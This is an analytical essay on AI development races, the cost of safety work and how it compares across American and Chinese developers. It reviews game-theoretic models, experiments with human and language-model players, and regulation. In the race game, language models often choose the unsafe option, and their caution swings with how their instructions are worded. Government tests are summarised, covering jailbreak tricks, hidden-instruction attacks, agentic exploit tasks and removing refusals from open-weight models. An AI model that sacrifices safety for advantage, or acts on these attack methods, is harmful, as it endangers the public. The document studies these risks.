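Gan chose the settings of this invented scenario to produce a 75% risk at full speed, so the percentages are not forecasts. The comparison between rows is more useful. Removing the advantage of arriving first cuts most of the risk. The last two rows still differ because of an externality, since each company counts only a third of the danger it adds.

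The two causes also reinforce each other, so the share attributed to each depends on which one is removed first. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if the externality is removed first. The average is 65%, so Gan's results don't justify blaming the race almost entirely on the prize.

Adding competitors still raises the risk in this softer contest. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four, even though Gan sets the total danger at any given shared speed to be the same for any number of companies.

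*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no final prize, in which two companies earn profits continuously. Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and either company can slow down or pause at any time. Disaster is possible only while the more capable system exceeds what safety research can handle.

Their result depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which disasters would happen in a race that starts level with safety research:

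- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the two companies cannot sustain a safe pace and will race.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, both racing and a safe pace are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium.

In this model, α is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes a safe pace easier to sustain.

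Greater danger can therefore deter a race, contrary to the claim that the threat of disaster cancels out. Fudenberg and Koh vary the rate of disaster while Tan varies its cost, but the main difference is the effect of slowing down. In the Suicide Region, slowing down leaves the danger unchanged because the rival deploys anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger for as long as it remains ahead. The middle case also has the two equilibria that Tan's comparison misses. When there is no single winner, competition still pushes developers towards speed, but the technology's level of danger also affects their choice.

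### Safety that costs less speed

Armstrong and colleagues make a unit of safety cost exactly one unit of capability. If it costs k units instead, the score becomes c − ks, and the same derivation gives a safety level of

Δ / (k × e)

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 when k is 1, 0.4 when k is a half, and 1 when k is a fifth. The leader gives up 0.2 of its capability each time but gets more safety for it. If k is zero, no team gains by cutting safety, and the race adds no danger.

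Some products may come close to this. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. In such a market θ may be zero or negative, and bringing rivals closer together need not make them less safe. But how a company uses the product can still create a trade-off. A car that drives itself on city streets as well as motorways is more useful to its owner, but making it equally safe costs more.

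A smaller tax may help less when developers value speed for its own sake. The leader in the Armstrong model gains nothing from finishing earlier than necessary, so it puts the whole saving into safety. In Gan's scenario, by contrast, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to the same speed. But they respond by raising the share of computing power for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Larger improvements have a similar effect, and faster racing cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the gain. Reducing the tax still makes the race safer, but forecasts of the benefit will be too optimistic if they ignore the companies' response.

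### Risks that developers don't know

Teams in the Armstrong model know exactly how likely their precautions are to work, while real developers have to guess. If a leader believes its precautions are twice as effective as they are, it may aim for a safety level of 0.4 and get 0.2. Teams still face pressure to cut safety, because that pressure comes from what they believe, but we can no longer infer the true risk from the safety levels they choose.

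The value of going slower is also uncertain, because it is unclear how much useful knowledge safety research will produce. Delay gives researchers more time to learn, but people may spend longer living with dangerous systems that nobody yet knows how to control. In Gan's scenario, if safety research produced no useful knowledge, slowing down would raise the risk, and even a rule shared by all developers would not require them to slow down.

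*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) tests fixed rules when safety research is more or less productive than expected. When that research is a quarter as productive as expected, a ceiling on risk raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points under one method of comparison and lowers it by about five points under another. So even if a race makes developers spend less on safety, a rule that slows them down won't necessarily make the outcome safer.

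Developers may also be wrong about how capable their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of capabilities reduces the danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react to each other afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can start racing as soon as they see that a rival has stopped holding back. If new models stay hidden until release, a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices, so it has more reason to start racing. At moderate levels of danger, the companies can sustain a safe pace only if the delay before release is short enough, while at high levels they can sustain it whatever the delay.

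Information therefore isn't always dangerous, even in models of a one-off race. Jensen and colleagues cite work in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

### Disagreement inside a developer

Each player in these models has a single set of preferences. Tan goes furthest by treating a whole country as one player, although the paper's American examples are companies competing with each other. The models also fit the resignations at OpenAI poorly, because those came from a dispute inside one developer about how much safety to give up.

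In the Armstrong model, a dispute like this could matter most within the second-place team. Suppose its executives think losing would be as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1), while its engineers have an enmity of 0.4. With a lead of 0.2, the leading team can maintain a safety level of only 0.2 if those executives decide, but 0.5 if the engineers can refuse to cut corners.

The leader chooses its own level of safety according to what it expects the second team to do, so the engineers' refusal would affect the leader only if the leader knew about it and believed it. Employees who publicly refuse to do unsafe work could therefore make a rival company safer as well as their own. Investors who publicly demand that their company win whatever the risk could have the opposite effect.

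Rivalry will still lower safety as long as the people in charge want to win. But their capabilities alone aren't enough to predict how much safety will fall, and two races that look equally close from outside could end with quite different levels of safety.

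## What happens when some developers pay and others do not

Teams in the Armstrong model choose a level of safety once, but real developers choose again with every AI system they build, after seeing some of what their rivals did. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race with many rounds, in which a developer that pays for safety may compete against one that doesn't.

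### The SAFE/UNSAFE race

Two developers each need to complete W steps. In every round, each developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs c and moves the developer forward one step. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. (The letters c and s had other meanings in the Armstrong model.) The alignment tax on a safe developer therefore includes both money and lost time.

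The developers also sell products along the way. The market is worth b in each round, and they share it in proportion to their speed. A developer's payoff for one round is:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays SAFE | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Developer plays UNSAFE | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

Suppose the market is worth 4 (b), safety costs a developer 1 (c), and an unsafe developer takes 1.5 times the market share of a safe rival (s). Two safe developers split the market, and each keeps 1.0 after paying for safety. If only one is safe, the unsafe one takes three-fifths of the market and earns 2.4, while the safe one earns 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after safety costs. Two unsafe developers earn 2.0 each.

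At these values, a developer earns more by playing UNSAFE whatever its rival does, and two unsafe developers earn twice as much per round as two safe ones. The case for safety therefore depends entirely on later risk. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that plays UNSAFE half the time runs half that risk. Han and colleagues also include a regulator that can catch unsafe developers, but the table omits this.

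### When safety is better for all but does not spread

The first developer to finish wins a prize, B, and developers that finish together share it. Suppose the prize is so large and the race so short that sales hardly matter. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish and an unsafe one needs W/s. Their average winnings per round are then:

| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
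| Developer is always safe | B/2W | 0 |
| Developer is always unsafe | (1 − p)sB/W | (1 − p)sB/2W |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if B/2W is greater than (1 − p)sB/2W, which simplifies to

p > 1 − 1/s

To work out which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whoever is doing better. If half the developers are safe and half are unsafe, the safe ones average half of B/2W, and the unsafe ones average half of (1 − p) × 3sB/2W. Unsafe play is ahead, and so more likely to take over, if

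p < 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, the two limits are 0.33 and 0.78, which match the paper's figures. At risk levels between them, every developer would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe play still spreads. For example, with a 60% risk, a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, two safe developers win 50 each per round, while two unsafe ones win 30 each. If one developer drops safety while its rival keeps it, the unsafe developer wins 60 per round and the rival wins nothing.

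Against a safe rival, a developer does better by playing UNSAFE only while p is below 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%. Above that, it is a Nash equilibrium for both developers to play safe. It is also an equilibrium for both to play unsafe, because a safe developer can never beat an unsafe one to the prize. Between 67% and 78%, imitation still favours the unsafe equilibrium, even though a developer would stay safe if it could be sure that its rival would too.

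When the risk of disaster is below 33%, Han and colleagues conclude that developers should all be unsafe and that regulation would do harm. This conclusion depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that winnings count per round, which makes finishing sooner valuable in itself. If we count winnings per race instead, two safe developers share the whole prize, while two unsafe ones share it only if they avoid disaster, so safety is better for both at any risk above zero. The two limits then become 0% and 67%.

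The other assumption is that only the developers' own payoffs matter. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by as much as the prize is worth, the lower limit would halve, from 33% to 17%. If it harmed them a hundred times as much, the limit would be about 0.3%. Han and colleagues consider disasters that also wipe out a safe rival's earnings, and the limits for a short race stay the same. But that rival has already lost the prize, so the disaster adds very little to its losses.

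Adding developers makes the problem worse. With five developers, the lower limit is still 33%, but the upper limit rises to 94%. A single unsafe developer can take the prize from any number of safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe one.

In a very long race, sales matter more than the prize, and the recommendation changes. With the same b, c and s and no regulator, developers earn more when all are unsafe, as long as the risk is below 50%. But safe play can spread once the risk passes 25%, if some developers start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. When the risk is between 25% and 50%, Han and colleagues would encourage more risk-taking, again without counting harm to outsiders. Copying helps little in a short race, because a rival that starts unsafe has already gained the deciding lead by the time others copy it.

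### Developers with unequal connections

In that model, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places up to about a thousand simulated developers on networks. Each developer races only against its neighbours and sometimes copies a neighbour with a higher total payoff.

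Placing developers on a regular grid, where each has four neighbours, changed almost nothing. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links and most developers have only a few, unsafe play in short races became much less common in the range where safety is better for all, though it didn't disappear.

The hubs seem to be responsible for the improvement. They take part in more races, so they earn more in total and others copy them more often. In short races, they also tend towards safety. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the improvement almost vanished. When the researchers instead made a few hubs play SAFE permanently, many other developers followed. In long races, one permanently safe developer in a thousand was usually enough to make everyone safe, as long as it was the largest hub.

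This result may not justify concentrating regulation on a few well-connected companies. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and most of them compete directly with each other, which is close to the original model, in which everyone races against everyone. The hubs are also no faster or more capable than other developers, so we can infer little from their behaviour about how a company with a large lead would behave. The result may apply better to the many smaller firms that build products on frontier models.

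### People in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also co-wrote both papers above, had people play the race online. They analysed data from 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company, and after every round both players could see each other's moves, earnings, risk and progress.

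The payoffs for each round were the ones worked out above (1.0, 0.6, 2.4 and 2.0). The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race, with a probability of

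maximum risk × share of rounds played UNSAFE

Participants played SAFE 36.0% of the time in groups where the maximum was 10%, 44.2% where it was 60% and 43.6% where it was 90%. Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but participants were no safer at 90%. Participants' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played either.

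The lower rate at 10% is hard to interpret. The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results had surprised them, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference is not statistically significant.

People facing a 90% maximum risk still played UNSAFE more than half the time, but a player reaches that maximum only by never playing SAFE. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player is safe throughout. If the other is also safe, each ends with 59 units. If the other plays UNSAFE once, that player wins the whole prize at a 10% risk of losing everything, and earns about 99 units on average. Even at the highest maximum, playing UNSAFE once therefore raises a player's average earnings a lot, as long as the rival doesn't respond in kind.

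A participant's odds of playing UNSAFE were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just played it. This was the clearest pattern in the data, but the researchers had not planned to test for it and warn that it may not be causal.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were further behind were more likely to play UNSAFE if both players had just played SAFE, but the difference is statistically significant only when the analysis includes the player's first move. Among players who had just played UNSAFE themselves, those further behind had a slightly lower estimated chance of playing it again. The rules could also explain some of the effect. Only a winner or tied player could suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to catch up could play UNSAFE for higher payoffs at no risk.

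A company that has fallen behind can still have an accident that hurts people outside the race. The experiment left out such harm, and its participants were strangers playing for a few pounds, so we can't use it to estimate how often real developers would cut safety. But it gives some support to the idea that one developer's shortcuts encourage another's.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants. They used 60 records of play for each model, one for each side of 30 races. Domingos and Han also worked on this paper, so none of this work is fully independent. The table shows how often five of the models, and the people, played SAFE at each maximum risk. The human figures leave out the first round.

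| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.0% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 87.7% | 84.9% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 42.3% | 50.4% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 27.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0% | 19.9% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 16.2% | 29.2% | 37.4% |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, played SAFE in 78% and 67% of the first five rounds. Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at the lowest maximum risk and almost never at the highest.

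GPT-5.4 nano came close to the human averages but did not play like a typical person. Pham and colleagues sorted all the records into eleven common patterns of play, and about half of this model's records fitted none of them. Human records covered all eleven, while those of most models covered only a few.

Instructions greatly affected how safely the models played. The researchers told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive liked risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If developers ever left decisions like these to AI agents, the agents' caution might depend mainly on what the developers had told them.

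It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. The researchers call all their findings exploratory.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5.4 nano played SAFE only 13% to 16% of the time, far less often than with two players. The extra rivals themselves may not be the cause, because adding players also lowered the payoff from playing safe. The market was still worth 4 per round, so two safe players would each earn 1.0 per round, while five would each lose 0.2.

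### How unequal safety adds up

An unsafe developer in these games mostly endangers its own earnings. If a catastrophe at any one developer would harm everyone, what matters is the chance that none of them has one. When the risks are independent, this is

(1 − first developer's risk) × (1 − second developer's risk) × …

and so on for every developer. The figures in this table are invented.

| Five developers | Chance of no catastrophe |
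|---|---|
| All have a 1% risk | 95.1% |
| Four have a 1% risk and one has 10% | 86.5% |
| Four have no risk and one has 10% | 90.0% |
| Four have a 1% risk and one has 5% | 91.3% |

One careless developer lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by almost nine percentage points. If the other four then became perfectly safe, they would recover only three and a half of those points. The careless developer could achieve the same gain by reducing its own risk from 10% to 6.3%. That would probably cost less, since it has likely skipped some inexpensive measures that the others already use.

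This is close to what economists call a weakest-link problem, in which the worst performer determines the result for everyone. It becomes exactly that if the risks overlap completely, as when all five developers rely on the same flawed method and the careful ones fail only in situations where the careless one fails too. The chance of no catastrophe is then 90%, however careful the other four are.

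The calculation also assumes that the careless developer is the most dangerous one. A reckless company's model can be too weak to do much damage, while a careful leader can still run a serious risk because its models are the most capable. If the leader in the example had a 10% risk despite its precautions and the reckless company had 1%, the numbers would be the same, but most of the risk would come from the leader.

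### Whether a careful leader can protect everyone

A more hopeful view is that a careful leading developer can defend against careless followers. It has the strongest systems first, so it could use them to find and repair weaknesses in widely used software before a follower's model can exploit them. It could also watch for attacks, or develop safety methods so cheap that even reluctant rivals would adopt them. A failure at a careless company would then be less likely to become a catastrophe.

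In the invented example, defences that stopped half of the careless developer's catastrophes would have the same effect as halving its risk. They would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 86.5% to 91.3%, more than all four careful developers could achieve by making their own systems perfectly safe.

To stay ahead, though, the leader may have to hurry, which could raise its own risk. If that risk rises from 1% to 3%, its defences must stop almost a fifth of the careless developer's catastrophes just to offset the increase. If it rises to 8%, they must stop more than two-thirds.

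The leader also has limited time, because it is paying a tax that the follower avoids. Measure its lead in months of work at its own pace, and let the follower work s times as fast. The follower catches up after

lead ÷ (s − 1)

months. A 12-month lead lasts two years if s is 1.5 and ten years if s is 1.1. A lower alignment tax therefore gives a careful leader much longer to prepare. The real time is probably shorter than the formula suggests, since followers can also copy the leader's discoveries.

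How well the defence works depends on the danger. Against cyberattacks, a leader could find many weaknesses early, but hospitals, banks and power companies would still have to install the fixes, and an attacker needs only one unfixed weakness. Biological weapons are harder to defend against, because a better model can't by itself manufacture and distribute a vaccine. If a follower lost control of a very capable system, the leader might have no time to respond.

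Careful leaders can also fail. OpenAI was at or near the front of the field at the time of the Hugging Face break-in. A leader that used its best systems to defend everyone would have to give those systems wide access to other organisations' software, so a failure by the leader would do more damage.

A careful leader seems most useful against harms that build up slowly or that others can repair. For sudden, irreversible harms, the weakest-link calculation is probably more accurate, and the leader would do more good by helping or persuading the least careful developer to improve than by perfecting its own precautions.

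## Whether developers in different countries would bear the cost

The least careful developer may be in another country, with a smaller budget and different laws. Whether it pays an alignment tax depends on what it can afford, what it is willing to spend and what governments require. Most of the debate concerns China, the main competitor of the United States in advanced AI. Europe matters mainly because its laws also bind American and Chinese companies that sell there.

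### What developers can afford

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed what they had spent on computing power for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these figures with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical safety programme that costs every developer $20 million.

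| Developer | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final training runs | Share a $20 million safety programme would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 9.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 14.2% |

Developers spend money on final training runs, which produce the models they release, and on experiments, synthetic training data and models they never release. OpenAI could pay for the safety programme by dropping a few experiments, but Z.ai would have to find a sum equal to three-quarters of what it spent on final training runs.

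The figures cover different periods and leave out staff and any hardware that Z.ai owns. But OpenAI's budget was 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's, so better data would probably still show OpenAI spending far more. Anthropic spent roughly $360 million on safety computing in the first half of 2026, by the estimate given earlier, which would have been enough to pay for all the research computing that Z.ai and MiniMax did in a year.

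Only some safety costs are fixed. Writing tests for dangerous abilities, building a secure place to run them and hiring people to attack the model cost about the same for a small company as for a large one. Monitoring costs grow with use, so a 20% overhead on monitored work is proportionally the same for both. A smaller company can also save on research by copying published methods, such as Anthropic's classifiers.

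Denain and Wu looked for similar savings in capability research. A company behind the frontier can learn what works from the leaders, so it should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of its spending into final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

Chinese developers also earn less. China's six leading AI companies together have about 10% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, partly because most of them publish their best models for free. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about half of what it spends each year on research computing.

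Z.ai could probably raise the money to spend more if its investors agreed, since its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion in the six months after it listed. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can draw on the profits of much larger businesses. A $20 million programme would be a serious expense for MiniMax but a trivial one for ByteDance, although both are Chinese.

Chinese developers also get less help from outside researchers. Independent safety research in China has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, which attributes this more to the country's charity rules than to any lack of concern. A 2016 law puts charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which makes it hard for rich donors to fund independent organisations. Chinese companies therefore have fewer local researchers whose tests and methods they can use for free.

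### How scarce chips raise the price

80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. When a developer can't get more chips, it has to delay other work to do safety work, so it loses more than the price of the chips used.

Suppose testing a new model takes 500 chips for a month. At $2 per chip-hour, which is within the range Denain and Wu use, that costs $720,000. A developer with 160,000 chips gives up 0.3% of its computing power that month, while one with 10,000 gives up 5% and might have to delay an experiment it needs for its next model. Monitoring takes the same share of each developer's computing power, but that share is worth more to a company already turning customers away for lack of chips.

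Chinese companies can get around part of the shortage by renting American chips in South-East Asian data centres, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes. The more they can rent, the closer the cost of their safety work is to the market price of the computing power it uses.

American export controls on advanced chips probably make safety work more expensive in China, but they also slow the AI development that makes safety work necessary. In Jensen and colleagues' model, whether the net effect is to improve safety depends on how sharply safety and performance conflict.

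### What developers choose to do

The broadest comparison of safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts used it to grade them. The table shows the overall scores, which run from 0 to 4.3, and three of the six subject grades.

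| Developer | Country | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C- | F | D |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | F | D- |
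| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one point. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is twice as large. Z.ai and Alibaba both score higher than xAI, so a company's nationality does not reliably predict how careful it is.

The institute warns that Chinese regulation may explain some of the low scores. American companies tend to publish voluntary promises, while Chinese companies tend to follow government standards, sometimes before they are final. A company that does what regulators ask may see little reason to make promises of its own.

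The subject grades give this some support. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on "Current harms," which depends mostly on how models behave in tests and on the record of real incidents. The two Chinese companies did much worse on risk assessment, getting an F because they had published so little to assess.

But the institute also notes that no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly deals with the risks of frontier AI, so a company could obey every rule and never test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. Regulation may even have raised some scores, since the institute says the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect it.

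DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had no published framework for managing severe risks, while all five American companies had one. Chinese companies have instead signed joint commitments, including a set on AI agent safety that has 13 signatories, according to *AI Safety in China #26* by Concordia AI, which also tests models itself. One of the Index's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic".

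According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, DeepSeek says it attacks its own models to find weaknesses and includes safety data in their training, and Tencent has a safety framework covering data, algorithms and operations. These descriptions don't show how much either company spends on safety. Finke's count of safety publications doesn't either, because it left out Chinese developers.

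Several events since June are better evidence that Chinese developers are willing to bear the cost. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, an archive of its briefings, lists a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September and, in October, new limits on using Moonshot's Kimi models for cyberattacks. Both measures can lose a company business. Mint reports that Moonshot had also begun a review after researchers got its models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons.

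ByteDance went further in October, when its AI research unit, Seed, set up a department for alignment and for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The department's head reports directly to the head of Seed, according to *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Chinese media described the department as the first of its kind at a frontier developer in China, where companies have usually left this work to their general compliance staff.

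Seed is hiring ten researchers and has promised the team computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. OpenAI reportedly fell short of its own promise of computing power to its superalignment team, but if Seed keeps its promise, each researcher will have far more than safety researchers usually get. Much of the new department is existing staff, including all of Seed's Responsible AI team, so the reorganisation itself may not have cost much.

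Seed's staff reportedly see safety as essential to selling agents at scale, but this gives them less reason to address dangers that customers don't notice. In the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, which suggests a similar imbalance.

Developers in the United States have become less willing to slow down for safety too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. If Chinese companies adopted the same policy, developers in each country would be waiting for those in the other to pause.

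### Government tests of Chinese models

Tests of finished models show what safety spending has achieved, regardless of what a company says about it. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models and found them behind American models in performance, cost and security.

A more detailed test followed in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with uneven safeguards:

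- It refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when testers used known tricks for getting round refusals.
- It never refused when testers had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.
- None of 31 publicly known attacks managed to hijack it through instructions hidden in emails, calendars or documents.

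Z.ai had evidently put some work into safety and made more progress than DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro was among the models CAISI used for comparison. But the work was patchy, because a model that refuses to discuss an attack but will carry one out protects against only the least skilled attackers.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and the American models under different conditions, so the comparison is not exact. The American models had the same safeguards the public gets, including separate programs that screen requests. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any screening that Z.ai may add to its online service, and acknowledges that the service might give different results.

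However, GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can run it without Z.ai's screening or alter it to remove its refusals. A classifier with a 1% overhead protects the public only from people who use the developer's own service, and training a model to refuse works only until someone undoes it. Chinese developers may therefore spend less on safeguards partly because safeguards are less effective for the open-weight models they sell.

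Moonshot's Kimi K3 did no better at refusing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in any test. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) But it was much less dangerous than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. In 41 tests of turning flaws into attacks, it never gained full control of a target, while the American models did so in 20 on average.

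A weaker model needs lighter safeguards, so a developer behind the frontier can reasonably bear a smaller alignment tax. That justification is getting weaker for Kimi K3, which completed an entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders, but many real networks are also poorly defended.

CAISI works for the US government, one side in this rivalry, and its 2025 report on DeepSeek emphasizes dangers to American national security. But a major think tank affiliated with the Chinese state also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

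### What the law makes developers pay for

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies must register their algorithms, carry out security assessments before launch, label AI-generated content, record where training data came from and make their models refuse certain requests. Rules issued in 2026 on human-like AI companions ban AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A company can hardly comply with that ban without checking its users' ages.

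The penalties are large enough to matter. Fines can reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of revenue, and regulators can suspend a service or remove it from app stores. For Z.ai, 5% of its 2025 revenue would be about $5 million, and being taken offline would probably hurt it more than the fine.

None of these rules targets loss of control or catastrophic misuse. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI ethics and risk monitoring but creates no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Much of the required spending goes toward controlling content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that some of what the Chinese state means by AI safety is "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

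Spending money on suppressing political answers doesn't stop a model from helping with a weapon. But a developer that has built test sets, filters and refusal training for that purpose can adapt them to another fairly cheaply. Such reuse may explain why GLM-5.2 did better at refusing forbidden questions than forbidden actions.

China could also extend these duties without passing a new law. Its technical standards are officially voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether companies have met binding rules, so companies treat them as compulsory. The main standards body has set up a working group on AI safety, led by the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. The second version of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document, covers catastrophic risks and open-weight models in more detail than the first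 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A third version came out in September 2026. If regulators began assessing companies against a standard on these risks, developers would have to pay for the tests.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks, keep them secure and report serious incidents, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which covers both loss of control over AI and AI help with weapons of mass destruction.

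These duties depend on where a company sells, so they also apply to a Chinese developer with European customers. Critics complain that the Act delays Europeans' access to new models, which would be a time-to-deployment tax imposed by law. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, came last in the Index, so the Act hasn't yet made it careful.

The United States has no comparable federal law, but some states have acted. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including loss of control and AI models helping people make weapons of mass destruction. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, and Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits.

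American and European laws therefore address the worst dangers more directly than Chinese law, but they mostly require testing and disclosure. Neither sets how much developers must spend. A company can comply without changing much. Calvin, for example, complains that Anthropic's SB 53 framework puts no binding limits on internal use. Chinese law gives regulators more power to decide whether a product goes on sale, but so far they have used it mainly to address other dangers.

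### Whether American restraint would give away the lead

Opponents of a slowdown argue that China wouldn't slow down too, so anything the United States gave up would benefit its rival. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, says that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counts. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Opponents of a slowdown also believe that a pause would leave an authoritarian government in control of the most powerful technology in history without making the world safer. According to China Media Project, the Communist Party wants AI as a source of national strength, which limits how far individual companies and scientists can act on their own concerns.

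Amodei accepts part of this argument. He thinks democracies can slow down, but by no more than their lead, and he wants export controls to make that lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian replies that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Without a target, democracies could keep trying to extend their lead and never slow down.

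Others argue that China has its own reasons to accept the alignment tax. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) traced how growing concern about extreme AI risks spread from Chinese scientists to policymakers, and cited a July 2024 Communist Party document that called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that one of China's seven most senior officials warned at Davos in early 2025 against unrestrained competition in AI. Chinese regulators have since warned that AI may go beyond human control.

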